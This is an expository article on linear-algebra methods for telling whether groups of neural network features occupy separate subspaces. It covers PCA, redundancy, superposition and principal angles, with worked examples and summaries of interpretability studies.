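# Methods for identifying distinct subspaces in neural network feature representations

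## What it means for two sets of features to occupy separate subspaces

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer takes in one list of numbers and outputs another. Researchers who study trained networks often single out two groups of these numbers, or of quantities computed from them, and ask whether the groups carry different information or the same. Methods for answering this question come mostly from statistics and linear algebra. They treat each group as spanning a subspace, the many-dimensional counterpart of a line or a plane.

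Whether two sets of features occupy separate subspaces matters in practice. If one set duplicates another, engineers can delete it to make the network smaller. Anyone who edits a network to change one behaviour also needs to know which other behaviours will change. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which steering a language model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

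The word "different" causes most of the confusion because two groups of features can differ completely in one sense and be identical in another, even in a layer of five units.

### The activation matrix

A unit is one coordinate of a layer's output, such as a single artificial neuron, and its activation is the number it gives for a particular input. A layer's activation matrix records the activations for a set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define a layer's representation as this matrix in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks. A feature set is a group of units, or of directions that mix several units, whose information an analyst wants to compare with another group's.

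Let *s* and *t* be two quantities that vary from image to image, such as the brightness of the picture and the roundness of the object in it, each measured relative to its average. Suppose they are uncorrelated, so the product *s* × *t* averages to zero over the images. A small layer has four units with values *a* = *s*, *b* = *t*, *c* = *s* + *t* and *d* = *s* − *t*. A fifth unit, *e*, equals another quantity *u*, which is uncorrelated with both *s* and *t*. If each quantity takes only the values 1 and −1, eight images cover every case.

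| Image | *a* = *s* | *b* = *t* | *c* = *s* + *t* | *d* = *s* − *t* | *e* = *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

We can plot this table in two ways. Each row holds five numbers, so each image is a point in a space with five axes, one per unit, called activation space. Each column holds eight numbers, so each unit is also a point, in a space with eight axes, one per image. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), a method for comparing layers, uses the columns and represents a neuron as the list of its responses over a dataset.

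A vector is a list of numbers, drawn as an arrow from the origin to a point. A linear combination of vectors multiplies each by some number and adds the results, as in 2*a* − 3*b*. The span of a group of vectors is the set of all their linear combinations. A subspace is any set that is the span of some group of vectors, such as a line, a plane, or a larger flat space through the origin. A basis is a group of vectors that spans the subspace and in which no vector is a linear combination of the others. The number of vectors in a basis is the dimension of the subspace. A plane through the origin, for example, has dimension two and infinitely many bases.

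Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is zero. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every vector in one is orthogonal to every vector in the other. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which two adjacent walls of a room are at right angles. The walls are not orthogonal subspaces because they share the vertical line of the corner, and a nonzero vector along that line is not orthogonal to itself.

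### Directions in the layer and patterns across inputs

For the sets {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}, the axes of *a* and *b* span one plane in activation space, and the axes of *c* and *d* span another. The planes are orthogonal and meet only at the origin. We can establish this without any images because the axes of activation space are perpendicular by construction. Any two groups with no unit in common therefore span orthogonal subspaces, whether the network is trained, untrained or a source of random numbers.

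The column space of a feature set consists of every response pattern across inputs that linear combinations of its features can produce. Since *c* = *a* + *b* and *d* = *a* − *b*, the set {*a*, *b*} can produce every pattern that {*c*, *d*} can. The reverse is also true, because *a* = (*c* + *d*)/2 and *b* = (*c* − *d*)/2. So the two sets are bases for the same column space, a plane in the eight-dimensional space of responses.

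Column space matters because the next layer takes weighted sums of its inputs. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) used this to justify representing a group of neurons by the span of its response vectors. If two groups have equal spans, any weighted sum of one group's responses can be matched on every input by a weighted sum of the other's. In the example, *wc* + *vd* equals (*w* + *v*)*a* + (*w* − *v*)*b* on all eight images, so a later layer could compute the same weighted sums from either pair.

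When Wang and colleagues compared networks trained from different random starting points, they found little match between the spans in most convolutional layers. Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, replied that networks can reach the same output through different hidden patterns, and that spans which do not match may still be isomorphic, that is, structurally alike as vector spaces. The point about outputs is sound, and is a reason to treat effects on the output separately. But isomorphism is too weak a test of similarity. Any two lines are isomorphic, so by that standard units *a* and *e* would count as one representation, although they follow unrelated quantities.

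Column space does not reflect scale, so a unit equal to *t*/1000 adds as much to it as a unit equal to *t*. Raghu and colleagues therefore first drop the lowest-variance directions, keeping enough to account for 99 per cent of the variance. Column space is also useless for comparison when there are too few inputs. With eight images, any eight units with linearly independent columns span the entire eight-dimensional space, so any two such groups have the same column space. Klabunde and colleagues relay this criticism, which applies whenever a layer has more units than the table has rows.

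The unit *e* gives an example of partial overlap. The column space of {*a*, *e*} contains every mixture of *s* and *u*, and that of {*c*, *d*} contains every mixture of *s* and *t*. The two planes share one line, the multiples of *s*, but each also contains directions the other lacks. If *b* + *e* replaces *e*, the directions outside the shared line are correlated too, since *t* + *u* has a correlation of 0.71 with *t*. Real feature sets nearly always overlap partially, so a useful method has to report the degree of overlap as well as whether the subspaces are separate.

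Writers often conflate different senses of separateness. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) treats a cosine of zero between two vectors as "complete independence". In *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models* (2025), a pruning study of the image network VGG-19, Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson warn that different feature sets may describe the same basis, but then call the feature sets themselves basis vectors. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) is more careful, explaining that orthogonality guarantees that reading along one direction picks up nothing written along the other, but does not guarantee statistical or causal independence.

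### Five senses of "distinct"

An input's score along a direction is the weighted sum of its activations, with the direction's entries as weights. Saying that two feature sets are distinct can mean at least five different things.

- No shared units: no unit belongs to both sets, or has a non-zero weight in both.
- No shared direction: the subspaces that the sets span in activation space meet only at the origin.
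- Orthogonal directions: every direction in one subspace is at right angles to every direction in the other.
- Uncorrelated scores: every score obtainable from one set is uncorrelated with every score obtainable from the other.
- Separate effects: changing the activations within one subspace alters some part of the network's output that changes within the other leave alone, and vice versa.

The table shows the answers for the example. Its last column compares the axis of *a* with the direction *a* − *c*, which mixes two units.

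| Sense | {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} | {*a*, *e*} and {*c*, *d*} | {*a*, *b*} and {*e*} | *a* and *a* − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared units | yes | yes | yes | no |
| No shared direction | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Orthogonal directions | yes | yes | yes | no, 45° apart |
| Uncorrelated scores | no, same column space | no, both contain *s* | yes | yes |
| Separate effects | depends on later layers | depends on later layers | depends on later layers | depends on later layers |

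Sets that share no unit are always orthogonal, and orthogonal subspaces never share a direction. For sets of whole units, the converses also hold, so the top three rows are equivalent tests. They can give different results when directions mix units. In the example, raising *s* by one moves the activations by (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), and raising *t* by one moves them by (0, 1, 1, −1, 0). These directions are orthogonal because their dot product is zero, but both involve *c* and *d*.

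Directions can be orthogonal or have uncorrelated scores, and neither property implies the other. In the example, the axis of *a* is orthogonal to the direction halfway between the axes of *c* and *d*, with weights of one half on each, but both scores equal *s* on every image because (*c* + *d*)/2 is *s*. The directions *a* and *a* − *c* are only 45° apart, yet their scores, *s* and −*t*, are uncorrelated.

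The algebra shows why. For two directions *p* and *q*, orthogonality depends on the dot product *p*ᵀ*q*, whereas the covariance of their scores is *p*ᵀΣ*q*. Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of units varies together. The two conditions agree for every choice of directions only when Σ is isotropic, meaning that all units vary equally and no two are correlated. Redundant layers are far from that. (The dot product also presupposes a way of measuring length, and Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, changes the angles in trained networks without changing their predictions.)

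Uncorrelated scores rule out a shared direction, provided the activations vary along every direction in the sets, since a shared direction would give both sets the same score. If every unit in one set has exactly zero covariance with every unit in the other, all their combinations are uncorrelated too. But small correlations between units don't guarantee small correlations between their combinations. In *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant*, Hamilton constructed a regression in which two predictors together completely determine a quantity that has almost no correlation with either one. Similarly, suppose one unit equals 10*u* + *s* and another equals 10*u*, where *u* and *s* are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The units' correlations with *s* are about 0.1 and 0, but their difference is *s*.

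Neither the geometry nor the correlations determine the effects on the output. If the next layer computes *y* = *a* + *b* and *z* = *c* − *d*, changing {*a*, *b*} affects only *y* and changing {*c*, *d*} affects only *z*, so the effects are separate even though the column spaces coincide. If the next layer computes *y* = *a* + *e* instead, *a* and *e* both change *y* even though they are orthogonal and uncorrelated. Separate effects also establish little about the geometry. Neither subspace can lie wholly inside the other, but the two may still share a direction, as {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *e*} do when the next layer passes on *a*, *b* and *e* as three outputs.

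*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* takes the stronger view that two features can change independently only if their directions are orthogonal. A layer with only two units, *a* and *c*, is a counterexample. Raising *s* moves its activations along (1, 1), and raising *t* moves them along (0, 1), so the two directions are 45° apart. Yet the weights (1, 0) recover *s* exactly, and (−1, 1) recover *t* exactly. Moving the activations along (0, 1) therefore changes *t* without changing *s*.

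*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes a feature's representation vector, the direction in which the feature moves the activations, from its probe vector, which holds the weights that recover the feature. In general, accurate recovery requires each probe vector to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors may lie close together, and so may the probe vectors. The stronger view holds in the special case where each feature's probe vector points in the same direction as its representation vector. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that, for the best linear readout, the condition for this is an isotropic covariance, as it was for scores.

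### Redundancy

A layer is redundant when it holds the same information in several places. The example has five units and only three dimensions of variation, so {*c*, *d*} is a second copy of {*a*, *b*}. Trained networks are much more redundant. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, picked units at random from the penultimate layers of image networks and trained a linear classifier on them alone. A classifier using 20 per cent of these units in a ResNet50, a standard image network, came within 5 per cent of the full layer's accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR10 image set.

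They also measured what fraction of units one can discard at random and still keep 90 per cent of the full layer's performance. For VGG16 on CIFAR10, it was 95 per cent. That layer has 4,096 units, so about 205 chosen at random are enough. Two such draws would have only about ten units in common, so they would seem almost entirely different if judged by shared units, even though either is enough to keep 90 per cent of the performance.

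Matching accuracy is a weaker condition than matching column spaces, however. On a task that depends only on *s*, the set {*a*} does as well as {*a*, *e*}, even though the two differ by everything that *u* contributes. This kind of redundancy depends on the task. On CIFAR10, 90 per cent of the ResNet50's units were redundant, but only 20 per cent were on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that two text embedding models lost very little classification performance when their embeddings were cut to 8 dimensions, 0.2 per cent of the original number, while document retrieval performance fell steadily as dimensions were removed.

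Nanda and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Above a certain size, *k* random units do about as well as the *k* directions of greatest variance in the whole layer, so random subsets tend to capture the same dominant patterns. Training the network to decorrelate its units did not remove the effect, but retraining with a narrower layer reduced it considerably. Redundancy can also grow as a network learns. *Shannon observables* (2025) tracked a small digit classifier and found that by the end of training, its deeper layers held information about the digit more redundantly than its first layer did, and depended less on particular neurons.

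Duplicate copies also interfere with causal tests. If a later layer responds when either *a* or (*c* + *d*)/2 is high, deleting either pair of units alone may change nothing, while deleting both removes the response. Finding no effect from deleting a set is therefore poor evidence that the set carries no information. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) measured something similar in Geneformer, a network for data on gene activity in single cells. The effect of deleting two features together was 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and for three features it was 0.59 times the sum.

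### Superposition

Redundant representations use more units than the information requires, but networks can also represent more features than a layer has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) named this superposition. A "feature" here is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and each feature has its own direction in activation space. A space of *m* dimensions holds at most *m* mutually orthogonal directions, so if there are more than *m* features, some of their directions must overlap. For example, three directions spread as evenly as possible in a plane are 120° apart. Some overlap between two feature sets may therefore result only from a shortage of dimensions.

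In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish superposition from a change of axes. Both produce polysemantic units, which respond to several features. In their example, rotating two orthogonal feature directions by 45° makes each unit respond to both features, but the directions stay orthogonal and no information is lost. Units *c* and *d* likewise each mix *s* and *t* without superposition.

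Column space is a less reliable guide under real superposition. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, a single unit *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, where each feature independently equals 1 with a small probability *p* and is otherwise 0. The best linear prediction of *f*₁ from *h* explains half of its variance, however small *p* is. A simple nonlinear rule, which keeps *h* when it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise, explains a share of 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), or 89 per cent at *p* = 0.1 and 99 per cent at *p* = 0.01. The column spaces of *h* and a second unit that follows *f*₁ exactly are two lines at 45°. Measured linearly, *h* has half of the information about *f*₁, but it has nearly all of it if the comparison allows for the nonlinear step that most network layers contain.

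Garg and colleagues show that if at most *k* features are active on any input, a layer needs a width roughly proportional to *k* for nonlinear recovery and close to *k*² for linear recovery, ignoring logarithmic factors in both cases. Linear methods can therefore miss features that a layer stores but only a nonlinear readout can recover.

Some evidence suggests that networks represent features that can occur together in orthogonal directions, so orthogonality may not show that features are independent. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained a toy network to represent 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one active per group at any time. After training, features from the same group overlapped, and features from different groups were orthogonal. Huang and Hahn's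 explanation is that overlap does little harm between features that never occur together and a lot between features that do. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding that correlated features tend to occupy orthogonal dimensions.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences generated from five hidden processes. The network represented each process in its own orthogonal subspace. Together these subspaces used about 10 dimensions, whereas a joint representation of all five processes would use 242. The separation also appeared when the processes influenced one another so that their states covaried, which shows that a trained network can represent correlated quantities in orthogonal subspaces. These experiments used synthetic data, and the subspaces may be less cleanly separated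 in large models trained on natural data.

### Which evidence bears on which sense

If two sets of features consist of whole units, counting the units they share is enough to determine how their subspaces are related in activation space. If the features are directions that mix several units, the count isn't enough, and the relation has to be measured with principal angles, the successive smallest angles between two subspaces. A large angle is weak evidence of separation in a wide layer, because even random directions are nearly perpendicular there. In 500 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. Principal angles can also be computed between the column spaces of the two sets' scores, after subtracting each column's mean, but they then measure correlation between scores instead of geometry in activation space.

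Principal component analysis and partial least squares correlation also use the scores, but unlike a comparison of column spaces, they give more weight to patterns with more variance. Clustering uses the scores indirectly, to check whether two sets of features sort the inputs into the same groups. It would find {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} equivalent, since the distance between any two images under one set is √2 times their distance under the other. Activation maximisation, which searches for the inputs that drive a set most strongly, gives clues about what the set responds to but can't by itself show whether two sets are separate in any of the five senses. Unsupervised algorithms for finding subspaces, such as Huang and Hahn's, typically impose orthogonality from the start and search for the division that makes the parts least dependent on one another.

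Testing whether two subspaces have separate effects requires changing the activations in one subspace, running the rest of the network, and observing what changes. The activation matrix alone is not enough because it doesn't show how later layers use the units.

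## Comparing directions of greatest variance with principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces a layer's units with perpendicular axes, ordered by how much the activations vary along each one. In a redundant layer, a few of these axes often account for most of the variation. Analysts use the axes to check whether two feature sets follow the same main patterns, and whether two properties of the input move the activations in different directions.

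### Computing the components

Let *X* be an activation matrix with *n* inputs as rows. The calculation has five steps.

1. Subtract each column's mean, so that every unit averages zero over the inputs.
2. Form the covariance matrix Σ = *X*ᵀ*X*/*n*.
3. Find the eigenvectors of Σ, which are the directions *v* for which Σ*v* = λ*v*. Scale each to length one and sort them by λ, the eigenvalue, from largest to smallest. These are the principal components.
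4. Multiply each row of *X* by a component to get that input's score on it.
5. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The result is the share of variance that the component explains.

The scores along a unit vector *v* have variance *v*ᵀΣ*v*, which is largest when *v* is the first eigenvector of Σ. Each later eigenvector maximizes the variance among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The number of components needed to account for some share of the variance, often 95 per cent, is a common estimate of how many dimensions a layer uses.

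In the five-unit layer of the previous section, *s*, *t* and *u* move the activations along perpendicular directions with squared lengths of 3, 3 and 1. Since *s*, *t* and *u* each have a variance of 1, the eigenvalues are 3, 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the components explain 43, 43, 14, 0 and 0 per cent of the variance. PCA therefore recovers the three dimensions along which the five units vary.

Most software finds the principal components without forming the covariance matrix, using the singular value decomposition of the centred matrix, *X* = *USV*ᵀ. The columns of *U* and *V* are perpendicular unit vectors, and *S* is zero except for the singular values on its diagonal. It follows that *X*ᵀ*X* = *VS*²*V*ᵀ, so the columns of *V* are the principal components, which are directions in activation space, and each eigenvalue is a squared singular value divided by *n*. The scores are *XV*, which equals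 *US*. The columns of *U* with non-zero singular values are therefore response patterns across inputs, and they form a basis for the column space of *X*.

### Correlating the scores of two feature sets

The simplest comparison is to run PCA separately on each feature set, over the same inputs, and correlate the two sets of scores on the first component. Bavaresco and colleagues did this for feature sets in VGG-19. In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) trained 20 copies of ResNet18, an image network, on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They kept the top 50 components of each copy's penultimate layer and correlated each component's scores with those of every component in the other networks. Grouping the strongly correlated components reduced the 1,000 components to 680 clusters. However, their cut-off was the 90th percentile of the correlations,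 so some pairs would have counted as matches even if all the correlations had been weak.

A low correlation between first components is poor evidence that two sets are separate. If one set has units 10*s* and *t*, and another has units *s* and 10*t*, the first component follows *s* in the first set and *t* in the second. Their scores are uncorrelated, yet the column spaces are identical. A high correlation can also mislead. The sets {10*s*, *t*} and {10*s*, *u*} have perfectly correlated first components, although each contains a quantity that the other lacks.

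Comparing all the retained components avoids both mistakes. Scores on different components within a set are uncorrelated, so if we square an outside score's correlation with each component and add the results, we get the share of that score's variance that the whole set can predict. In the first example, the score that follows *s* has a correlation of 0 with the other set's first component and 1 with its second. The squares add up to 1, so the other set predicts the score completely.

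### Varying one factor at a time

An analyst who controls the inputs can build a subspace for each factor (a property of the input) instead of starting from groups of units. In vary-one analysis, Shai and colleagues fix every factor but one, run many inputs that differ only in that factor, and subtract the batch's mean activation. They repeat this with the other factors fixed at different values, pool the centred batches, and run PCA. Subtracting each batch's mean removes the contribution of the fixed factors, so the top components span the directions in which the chosen factor moves the activations.

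Suppose a layer has three units equal to *s*, *t* and *s* × *t*. Raising *s* raises the third unit when *t* is fixed at 1 and lowers it when *t* is fixed at −1. Pooling the two cases gives *s* a two-dimensional subspace, spanned by the axes of the first and third units. Likewise, *t* gets the subspace spanned by the axes of the second and third units. Without the third unit, each factor would have only one dimension. If the procedure finds more dimensions for a factor than it needs, that is a sign that the network represents the factor jointly with others.

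Vary-one analysis requires factors that the analyst can set independently. Where one hidden process influences another, Shai and colleagues instead fit a linear regression that predicts each factor from the activations, and use the span of the regression weights as that factor's subspace. Regression may give a different subspace because it finds a factor's probe vectors, whereas vary-one analysis finds its representation vectors. Shai and colleagues also caution that an accurate regression doesn't imply orthogonal subspaces.

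### Adding up the dimensions

Once each factor has a subspace, counting dimensions gives a quick test for shared directions. For two subspaces *A* and *B*, linear algebra gives

dim(*A* + *B*) = dim(*A*) + dim(*B*) − dim(*A* ∩ *B*),

where *A* + *B* is the span of their union and *A* ∩ *B* is what they have in common. In the three-unit layer, the two factors have two dimensions each and their union has three, so they share one direction, the axis of the product unit.

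If the dimensions of the subspaces add up to the dimension of their union, the subspaces share no direction. Shai and colleagues treat this equality as a sign of orthogonality, but it also holds for two lines at 45°. With more than two subspaces, a sum larger than the dimension of the union is also harder to interpret, because it can occur even when no two subspaces share a direction. For example, three different lines in one plane have a total of three dimensions, but their union has two.

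Real activations vary slightly in every dimension, so analysts count only the components needed to reach a threshold of explained variance, and the result depends on that threshold. Suppose two factors each vary the activations along a single line, with equal variance. The first component of the pooled data explains (1 + cos θ)/2 of the variance, where θ is the angle between the lines. At a 95 per cent threshold, the union counts as two-dimensional whenever θ is more than about 26°. Unequal variances produce the opposite error, in which the test indicates a shared direction that doesn't exist. If the lines are perpendicular but one factor has 100 times the variance of the other, a single component explains 99 per cent of the pooled variance, so the union counts as one-dimensional.

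### A network trained on five hidden factors

Shai and colleagues used these procedures in their study of transformers trained on five hidden processes. At each step, three of the processes each emitted one of three symbols, and the other two each emitted one of four. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations of symbols became a single token, and a start token brought the vocabulary to 433. Each token was a plain integer, with no indication that it represented five symbols.

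Predicting the next token well requires estimating the state of every process. Each estimate is a set of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it varies in two dimensions. A factored representation stores the five estimates separately and needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A joint representation stores a probability for every combination of states and needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. The extra dimensions hold products of the separate estimates, like the third unit in the example above. The factored representation loses no information when each token updates the five estimates separately.

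At the start of training, about 100 components were needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance in the network's last layer, and after training, 11 were enough. This should be compared with the predictions at the same threshold, 10 for the factored form and 135 for the joint form, because many of the 242 joint dimensions have little variance. The main network was only 120 units wide, so it could not have represented 135 dimensions. A network 480 units wide provides stronger evidence, because it could have held the full joint representation and still learned the factored one.

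Vary-one analysis showed a slightly less clean separation between the factors. Before training, each factor took up about as many dimensions as all five together, so their subspaces overlapped almost completely. After training, the dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, while their union had 12. The two four-symbol processes needed four components each to reach 95 per cent of the variance, which would account for the 14 if the other three needed two each. The overlap score, a measure of how far two subspaces coincide, fell for all ten pairs of factors, but only for the first two components of each factor. The factors therefore had nearly orthogonal planes, and partly shared some smaller variation outside those planes.

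The separation was already present in the token embedding, the table of vectors that the network looks up before its first layer. After training, this table had about 12 non-negligible singular values. Recording the five symbols separately takes 12 dimensions, two for each symbol with three possible values and three for each symbol with four.

Shai and colleagues then made the factored form inadequate by passing the tokens through a noisy channel, which replaced each token with a random one with probability ε. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, and this uncertainty makes the estimates of the five processes depend on one another, so a network that keeps the estimates separate predicts less well than it could. At every noise level up to ε = 0.5, the networks still fell to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to 10 at noise levels up to ε =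 0.05, but at higher levels they slowly added dimensions and their predictions improved.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for factored representations, but the early collapse may have a simpler explanation. If separate estimates of the factors remove most of the prediction error, gradient descent would learn them first because they bring the largest gains, even without a preference for factoring. The dimension count also can't rule out dependencies between the factors, since a network could store them in the 5 per cent of the variance that the threshold leaves out.

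Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, gave similar but less clear results. A simple recurrent network with 32 units needed 10 components to explain 95 per cent of the variance, and one with 64 units needed about 16.

### From synthetic data to pretrained models

Because the data are synthetic, the researchers know the factors. They could calculate the expected number of dimensions before training, and the prediction could have failed. The result shows that ordinary next-token training can produce factored representations even when the network has room for joint ones. It doesn't show how often this happens with natural text, where the factors are unknown and may not be independent.

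In *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, a follow-up on data from a mixture of sources, Ray, Riechers and Shai report that low-dimensional structure appears most cleanly when the initial weights are small. They also found that activations filled fewer dimensions on inputs that clearly came from one source. A dimension count therefore depends on which inputs the analyst pools.

*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) tested ten existing language models on documents written to switch between English and German every three sentences and change topic every four. The two factors were the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic change, and the analysis used the values 0, 1 and 2 for each. For each factor, the average activations at these values are three points,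 which define that factor's plane.

The language and topic planes were not orthogonal. The smaller of the two angles between them averaged 53.9°, compared with 79.7° for unrelated planes in the same 100-dimensional space. Yet removing the language plane from the activations eliminated 84 per cent of a retrained decoder's above-chance accuracy on language, while removing the topic plane eliminated only 1.6 per cent. For topic, removing the topic plane eliminated 57 per cent of above-chance accuracy, and removing the language plane eliminated 2.8 per cent.

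Zhang and Marin-Llobet also measured how far the two factors combined by simple addition. Each factor had three values, giving nine combinations whose average activations can vary in eight dimensions. Four of these dimensions are additive and four are interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the other, so with shuffled labels, about half of the variance came from interactions. With the real labels, the share was 10.1 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for simulated data that were exactly additive apart from sampling noise. The models were therefore close to the factored form in additivity but well short of it in orthogonality. The documents were still artificial, with four-word sentences and factors that varied independently by design.

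### Arbitrary signs, ties and dominant units

Some of PCA's problems are algebraic and affect any network. If *v* is an eigenvector, so is −*v*, and the choice between them is arbitrary. A correlation of −0.9 between two sets' scores therefore means the same as one of 0.9. Jiang and colleagues take absolute values for this reason. Averaging signed correlations over several layers or networks can give a mean near zero even when every individual correlation is strong.

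Equal leading eigenvalues cause more trouble because the first component is then not unique. In the five-unit layer, *a* and *b* are uncorrelated and have the same variance, so every direction in their plane is an equally valid first component. The same holds for *c* and *d*. The first component could follow *s* in both sets, or *s* in one and *t* in the other. The correlation between the first components could therefore have any magnitude from 0 to 1, even though the two sets have identical column spaces.

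Exact ties between eigenvalues are rare in real data, but near-ties have almost the same effect. Suppose two components have eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, and a change in the sample of inputs introduces a small covariance δ between their scores. The components then rotate by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2δ/(λ₁ − λ₂). With δ = 0.02, a gap of 2 between the eigenvalues gives a rotation of 0.6°, while a gap of 0.02 gives 32°. Neither rotation changes the plane that the two components span. When eigenvalues are close, comparing whole subspaces is safer than comparing single components, as is checking that the components reappear in random halves of the data.

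PCA also depends on the units' scales. If unit *e* in the five-unit layer becomes 10*u*, its variance rises from 1 to 100, and the first component becomes the axis of *e* and explains 94 per cent of the total variance. A few very active units can dominate the leading components of a real layer in the same way. The usual remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation before running PCA, but this gives an almost silent unit the same weight as a very active one, so it may amplify noise. Neither choice is right for every purpose, and a conclusion that holds under only one of them depends on how the units are scaled.

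### Variance and importance

A more serious problem is that a network may rely heavily on a feature that accounts for little of the variance in its representations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs equalled 1. The networks output both features perfectly on new data, so both mattered equally to the output.

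Lampinen and colleagues predicted every unit's activation from each feature separately and calculated how much of the total variance this accounted for. *Representation biases*, a later essay by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard one for about 5 per cent. A plot of the first two components showed two clusters, which corresponded to the two values of the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. Training on more easy features pushed the hard one into still later components.

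If two feature sets both contain the easy feature and each contains a different hard one, their first components will correlate almost perfectly, so the sets will look like duplicates.

The imbalance has at least two causes. Networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Networks can also compute a complicated feature in more ways, through different intermediate steps, and these spread its variance over several patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the hard feature first and also counted every pattern relevant to it, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10 per cent of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

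Features that are harder to learn sometimes account for more variance than easier ones. In one experiment with images of single objects, shape accounted for more variance than colour in residual networks (which add each block's input to its output), although colour was easier to learn. In small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, the harder feature accounted for slightly more variance. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that it always favours easier features.

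One objection is that "bias" is the wrong word, because the variance reflects real differences between the features. These differences have practical consequences. For example, Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer on the hard feature with a much smaller change to the activations than the easy feature required. In their 2025 essay, they sympathize with this view but reply that an analyst who equates variance with importance will still draw biased conclusions about what the network computes. Their reply seems right for judging separateness, which requires finding out what each set contains and not only what it contains most of.

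In some networks, variance is a better guide. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, trained simple classifiers on the top components of each block of a ResNet-18 that sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. In the second half of the network, components holding only 20 to 40 per cent of the variance, usually just two or three of them, were enough to reach 90 per cent of the best accuracy. The network had a single task, and by its later blocks the activations for images of the same class had nearly converged on one point, so the largest differences in the activations were between classes.

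In the earlier blocks, by contrast, a linear classifier's accuracy kept rising as Harley and colleagues added components, up to the full set, so the low-variance directions held useful information as well as noise. They therefore question the common practice of keeping enough components to explain 90 per cent of the variance. In this network, that rule would keep far more components than classification needs in the later blocks and discard useful directions in the earlier ones.

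Giving every direction equal weight doesn't solve the problem either. Lampinen and colleagues point out that in the simple network with two outputs, all but two dimensions of the penultimate layer must be irrelevant to behaviour, so ignoring variance would give noise the same weight as the features. Shi and colleagues note that methods trained to reconstruct activations by minimising squared error also prioritise directions according to their variance. Researchers can confirm that a component matters by changing it and observing the output. But they usually use PCA or a similar tool to choose what to change, so they may never test a feature with little variance.

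## Measuring the angles between two subspaces

Principal angles measure how close two subspaces come to each other, so they can distinguish two nearly parallel lines from two perpendicular ones, which counting dimensions can't do. The calculation needs only a basis for each subspace, which can come from PCA, vary-one analysis, the weights of trained classifiers or experiments that change activations.

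### Principal angles and the overlap score

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to the two that form the first. Each later angle is the smallest among vectors perpendicular to all the earlier pairs, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. Subspaces of dimensions *m* and *n* therefore have min(*m*, *n*) principal angles, each between 0° and 90°.

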